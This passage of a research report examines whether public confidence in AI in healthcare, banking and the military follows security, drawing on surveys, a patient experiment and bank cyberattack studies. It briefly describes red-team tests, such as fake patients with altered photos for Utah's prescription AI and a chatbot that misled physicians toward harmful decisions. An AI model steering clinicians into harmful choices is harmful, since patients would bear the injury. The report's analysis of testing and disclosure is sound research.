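Utah could learn more by also running its own test attacks. With the company's agreement, testers could pose as patients at every stage and submit altered photographs or false histories, and someone could cancel any resulting prescriptions before a pharmacy filled them. If the system and its reviewers caught all of 30 such attempts, the state could be fairly confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten attacks of the same kind. The testers would have to keep inventing new kinds of attack, and the reviewers should not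 know which week the tests will take place.

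## Whether public confidence follows security

Showing that public confidence depends on security requires evidence about people as well as systems. Some of this evidence comes from surveys and experiments, and some from what customers did after attacks on their banks.

### What surveys ask about security

About seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Three other surveys asked related questions. The OECD asked about government agencies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, includes a 30-country survey by the polling company Ipsos. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) presents the latest round of its survey with Bentley University.

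| Survey | Who answered | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Will more use of AI make your personal information more or less secure? | 71% less, 3% more, 10% not much difference, 16% not sure |
| OECD | People in OECD countries, 2025 | How confident are you that government agencies using AI will protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse? | 32% confident |
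| Stanford HAI | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, spring 2025 | Do you trust companies that use AI to protect your personal data? | 48% agree |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% "a lot" or "some" |

None of these four questions is about manipulation of the system itself. Three are about personal data, and the fourth uses the word "responsibly", which could mean many things.

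Probably few respondents had hospital software or fraud filters in mind. When Pew asked Americans what type of AI they thought of first, 29% mentioned chatbots, 1% mentioned medicine or health care, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents. Many people also have no firm view. On each of the OECD's questions about government AI, up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

### What people worry about

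F-Secure's *AI Adoption in an Era of Conditional Trust* describes a 2026 survey of 10,000 consumers. Asked for their biggest concern about the security or safety of AI assistants, 42% chose inaccurate or misleading answers, 4% chose a risk to their devices or accounts, and 2% chose AI being persuasive or manipulative. Asked separately what might stop people from using AI for advice on security, 6% chose the worry that AI "could be misused or manipulated".

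F-Secure sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people worry about security. Its finding that they worry more about wrong answers is therefore easier to believe. But the percentages for each question add up to about 100%, so each respondent apparently chose only one option. The 94% who did not choose manipulation may still care about it.

Worry about wrong answers also overlaps with worry about manipulation, since attackers usually want the AI to give a wrong answer. A patient who fears bad advice would presumably object to an attacker causing it, but most people may never have thought about how someone could do that.

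When people do ask for security, they mainly mean privacy and protection from scams. A second survey, F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), covered 1,500 people in the United States and Britain. The 280 who did not use chatbots were asked which security features would matter most to them, and they most often chose detecting AI-made scams or manipulation (46%), preventing the storage or sharing of data (45%) and blocking harmful or manipulative content (43%). "Manipulation" here seems to mean manipulation of the user, not of the model.

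Among Americans who avoid chatbots, the most common major reason given to Pew was lack of interest, at 60%. Worry about how companies would use their personal information was a major reason for 54%, and doubts about accuracy were a major reason for 45%.

Security cannot address some of the other complaints. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. A bank could make its fraud model impossible to evade and still have customers who dislike AI because it might take their jobs.

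### Using what one does not trust

Chatbot use in the United States has grown even as distrust of AI has risen, which suggests that people don't need to feel secure before using AI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the American polling company Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Chatbot use grew from 31% of adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

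The two trends moved apart only recently. Morning Consult also tracks net trust in ten AI brands (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it). The average rose from 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, while use was also rising. It then fell to between 8 and 9 by April 2026, still above its January 2025 level.

Pew's figures provide a firmer test because they come from the same people at the same time. In its survey, 51% did not use chatbots and 71% expected AI to make their information less secure. Even if every non-user was among the pessimists, some users must have been too:

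71% − 51% = 20%

At least one in five American adults therefore uses chatbots while expecting AI to make their data less secure. That is about two in five chatbot users.

Differences between countries are also evidence against a simple link between security and public confidence. ChatGPT's net trust is 80 points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. People in different countries may use survey scales differently, but the product's technical security can hardly differ enough between the United States and Canada to explain the gap in trust.

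In the smaller F-Secure survey, 51.4% of non-users said they still would not use a chatbot if it came with a strong security guarantee. With only 280 people, the true figure could be from about 46% to 57%. Among those whose only stated objection was distrust, 70% would still refuse, compared with 51% of those who saw no need for a chatbot. The guarantee thus appealed less to the people whose distrust it would have to overcome, although each of these groups had just over 70 members.

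But the 51.4% does not measure the effect of a guarantee, because F-Secure did not ask a similar group about using chatbots without one. In Pew's survey, which offered no guarantee, 67% of American non-users said they were unlikely to try a chatbot in the next year. The difference could mean that a guarantee would persuade some people, or it could reflect different questions and samples. The phrase "security guarantee" is also vague, and no supplier could honestly promise that nobody would ever manipulate its model.

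*The AI Trust Paradox* (Paganini, 2026) reports that 81% of the people Thales surveyed about partner organisations would trust such an organisation more if it used AI to strengthen its security. The result suits Thales, another company that sells security products, and a Thales marketer wrote the article. People often agree when a pollster suggests that more security would be good, but their agreement does not show that they would change their behaviour.

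### What patients choose in an experiment

An experiment can go beyond the correlations between opinions found in surveys and show whether changing one thing about a system changes people's confidence. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The team randomly varied six features of the visits.

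| Feature | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing the visit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | AI performs worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI performs as well as a specialist | AI performs worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI performs as well as a general practitioner | AI performs worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
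| A clinician is present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Training data represent the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approved by the FDA | Not approved | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital | Not certified | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 |

People always chose one of two visits, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. A clinician's presence raised the chance from about 41% to about 59%. Trust ratings followed much the same pattern as the choices.

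These results support the view that confidence depends on performance and institutions, but they do not rule out a role for security, because none of the six features described resistance to attack. A security test might influence patients through an official label. Few people could judge the evidence behind an FDA approval, yet the approval alone made patients more willing to use the AI. Researchers could easily add a seventh feature to the experiment, such as whether independent testers had managed to fool the system, to measure how much security matters to patients compared with accuracy or a doctor's presence.

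Patients gave more weight to the clinician than to any single approval, although a clinician may offer little protection against manipulation. In the experiment described earlier, only two of the 225 physicians suspected that the chatbot was steering them towards harmful decisions. A hospital could therefore gain patients' confidence with a safeguard that would often fail against an attacker.

Some visits used AI trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people. Respondents liked these visits no less than visits where the clinic gave no information about the training data. They may have assumed the worst when the clinic said nothing, or they may not have seen why the data mattered.

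The choices were hypothetical, and a rash is a moderate risk. Someone facing surgery might care more about each feature, or have no choice of clinic.

### What depositors do after an attack

Bank customers can move their money, so their behaviour measures confidence better than a survey does. In *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*, Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas studied 16 attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders stole customers' information from small American banks. They compared branches of the hacked banks with branches of similar-sized banks in the same counties, before and after each attack.

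Deposit growth at the hacked banks' branches fell by 20 percentage points relative to unaffected branches. For example, if deposits at an unaffected branch grew by 10%, deposits at a comparable branch of a hacked bank would shrink by about 10%. Large banks nearby gained deposits, but other small banks did not. The hacked banks also began to offer higher interest rates, which suggests that customers wanted compensation for staying.

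Customers did not react the same way when banks lost data through everyday mistakes, such as accidental disclosure. Those incidents usually exposed less information, so the size of the incidents, as well as their cause, may explain the difference.

Other studies found an effect in the same direction, but not clearly of the same size. The IMF described the loss of deposits at smaller American banks as "modest and somewhat persistent" and said that no significant bank run had followed a cyberattack. *Ruffle Feathers* (Huynh, Yang and Phan, 2026), a study of American bank branches from 2010 to 2023, also found that money moved from attacked banks to local competitors. The 20-point estimate comes from only 16 attacks, so a few unusual cases could have affected it.

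The studies also differ on which depositors withdraw their money. Gogolin and colleagues found larger falls in deposits among customers who probably knew less about cyber risk, whereas Huynh and colleagues found larger withdrawals in counties with higher financial literacy. Both could be right, since someone who understands interest rates may know little about computer security. It is still unclear whether teaching customers more would make them calmer.

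This is the best evidence that a security failure can change what people do, but it concerns stolen data. A bank can't recover stolen personal details, but it can often refund money taken by a thief who evades its fraud model, and the customer may never learn that a model was involved. Customers could therefore react much less strongly to a manipulated model.

### Trust after an attack on a hospital

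According to *Cybersecurity in the Healthcare Sector*, a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, attacks on health records undermine public confidence in state institutions. One survey measured something close to this.

In September 2020, criminals locked 30 servers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf with ransomware, software that blocks access to data until the victim pays. The hospital sent an emergency patient to another city, and she died soon afterwards. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes a survey of 707 people in the surrounding state a few weeks after the attack. Researchers compared those who knew about the attack with similar people who did not.

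People who had heard the news were less confident that the German government could prevent future cyberattacks. The difference was 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6, though it could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.4. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard the news, so people who follow the news closely may also have differed in other ways.

People who knew about the attack were angrier, and angrier people had more confidence in the government. They also felt more dread, which was associated with less confidence. The researchers attributed the overall fall in confidence to dread outweighing anger. But in their figures the two effects almost cancel out, at +0.07 points for anger and −0.06 for dread, so something else must explain nearly all of the fall.

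The survey is evidence that people may blame the authorities for an attack on a hospital. It included no questions about confidence in the hospital or in AI, so it is not evidence that people would refuse a diagnosis from the hospital's software.

### Hidden attacks and public demonstrations

People can react only to attacks they hear about, so confidence may remain high when it should fall, and fall when nobody has come to harm:

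| | Nobody finds out | The public finds out |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that injures patients or costs customers money | Confidence stays the same, although the system deserves less | Confidence will probably fall |
| A harmless demonstration of a weakness | Confidence stays the same, although the system deserves less | Confidence may fall, although nobody has suffered |

The physicians the chatbot misled are an example of the first case. The bank studies suggest that publicity matters. Wang and Durongkadej found that insured deposits often dipped in the quarter when a breach became public, according to Elon University's *Elon research examines the financial fallout of bank data breaches*. The US government protects insured deposits if a bank fails, so fear of losing savings is unlikely to explain the dip. Huynh and colleagues found larger withdrawals where people had better access to media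 and digital networks.

Public attention can affect how depositors behave even without an attack. Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, studied American banks from 2009 to 2022. When a bank attracted more attention on Twitter, depositors became more likely to withdraw its less stable deposits if its performance worsened. This held after the team accounted for how negative the tweets were. The more stable core deposits did not become more sensitive to performance.

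There is less evidence about how harmless incidents affect public confidence. In 2022, the FBI announced that it had stopped an attack on a Boston hospital before it did any damage. IGCC uses the case to argue that even a failed attack can reduce trust, but gives no measurements of trust in Boston. The Düsseldorf attack caused harm, so it cannot show how people respond to harmless incidents. Utah still expanded its prescription pilots after Mindgard published its harmless test of Doctronic's chatbot. None of the studies described here told a randomly chosen group about a harmless attack on an AI system and compared its confidence with that of a group that was not told.

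A fall in confidence after a demonstration can be reasonable. If testers show that stickers can fool a hospital's software, patients have learned about a real weakness. They make a mistake if they keep avoiding the software after the supplier has fixed it, or if they switch to another product that nobody has tested. The depositors who moved to large banks may have made the second mistake, since a bank's size alone does not show that it is secure.

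If disclosing a flaw lowers public confidence, institutions could have a reason not to look for weaknesses. Suppose two hospitals use equally vulnerable software. One pays for a test, repairs the flaw and publishes the result, while the other does nothing. The first hospital is safer but may lose patients to the second. A rule that made every hospital test its software and publish the results would remove the second hospital's advantage.

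Institutions can also influence how people react. In the Düsseldorf survey, people who knew more details of the attack felt less dread. Gomez and Shandler, two of the researchers, therefore advise leaders to release more information after an attack so that people understand its limits. The advice is sensible, but people who felt less dread may have been more willing to read about the attack, and knowing more had no clear direct effect on confidence.

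People who already distrust AI may hardly react to either kind of news. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), an experiment with misleading AI explanations, trust fell most among people who had trusted AI at the start. Those who already distrusted it gave low ratings whether or not the explanation was misleading. Their ratings had little room to fall, which partly explains the difference. But F-Secure found that people who distrusted chatbots were also the least interested in a security guarantee. News about security may mainly affect people who are fairly confident or undecided.

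### Patients and clinicians

Patients' confidence matters most when they can refuse, because someone who distrusts a hospital's AI may go elsewhere or, as Bracic and colleagues warn, avoid care altogether. In Morning Consult's survey of 1,048 Americans, almost as many trusted hospitals and other healthcare providers to use AI responsibly as did not, for a net score of −1. The international survey *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis.

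In a 2024 Pew survey cited by Stanford HAI, 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of American adults. The experts presumably know more about the technology's weaknesses, so greater knowledge does not always reduce confidence. They also work on AI, which gives them other reasons for optimism.

A clinician's confidence in an AI system has more direct consequences than a patient's, because the clinician decides whether to act on the system's output. Clinicians can ignore good advice if they trust the system too little, or pass an attacker's error on to a patient who trusts them if they trust it too much. Hospitals therefore need to tell clinicians about the system's weaknesses, even if this makes them less confident in it.

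### Depositors and investors

Banks scored −7 on Morning Consult's measure, slightly worse than hospitals. People are especially wary of letting AI move their money. Only 7% of the consumers in Thales's survey would be happy for an AI agent to make financial transfers, while 34% would let one cancel unused subscriptions. That caution could equally reflect fear of fraud or fear of an ordinary mistake.

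Depositors who lose confidence in a bank can threaten its survival even if their fears are unfounded. A bank lends out much of the money it holds, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If enough customers believed a false rumour that someone had taken control of a bank's AI, their withdrawals could damage the bank even though its systems were secure.

Investors can react faster than depositors. Wang and Durongkadej found that a bank's shares fell the day after it announced a breach, and that the effect could last up to three quarters. The fall may reflect the expected cost of repairs and lost business rather than a loss of trust in the bank's technology.

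### Soldiers and voters

None of the surveys described here reports a question about military AI. The closest figure in Morning Consult's survey is the net score of −28 for the federal government as a whole, from tax offices to the armed forces.

Voters influence what armed forces may do with AI, and their opinions depend on more than security. Pew asked Americans in August 2024 and February 2026 how confident they were that the government could regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president between the surveys is a more likely explanation than any change in the security of AI.

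Belief in appropriate regulation of new technology was the strongest predictor of optimism about government AI among the attitudes the OECD linked to it, ahead of confidence in how public bodies handle personal data. Ordinary failures, with no attacker involved, can also damage confidence. The OECD describes how a system in the Netherlands led the government to wrongly accuse 26,000 families of fraud.

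No one has yet tested the suggestion that a rumour of poisoning alone might make military commanders abandon a sound system. An army could test it in an exercise by giving several units the same recognition system, telling half of them that a red team had fooled an earlier version, and counting how often each unit overruled the system.
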